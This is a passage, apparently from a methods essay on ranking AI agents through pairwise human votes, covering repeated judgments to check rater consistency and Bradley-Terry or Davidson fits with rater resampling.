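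Asking raters to judge some pairs twice can help distinguish carelessness from taste. In the painting study, each expert judged 30 pairs twice and gave the same answer both times for between 78.3% and 93.3% of them. Someone who contradicts their own votes is probably guessing or not paying attention, while someone who repeats an unusual choice probably means it. With agents, the second viewing should come long after the first, so that the rater doesn't remember the earlier answer. Each repeat takes as long as a new vote, so organisers could probably use them only for the raters who vote most.

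For most agent rankings, an ordinary Bradley-Terry or Davidson fit with rater resampling is a better choice than a detailed model of each rater. The organiser doesn't have to decide whose taste is correct, and the resampling still shows when a few people determined the result.
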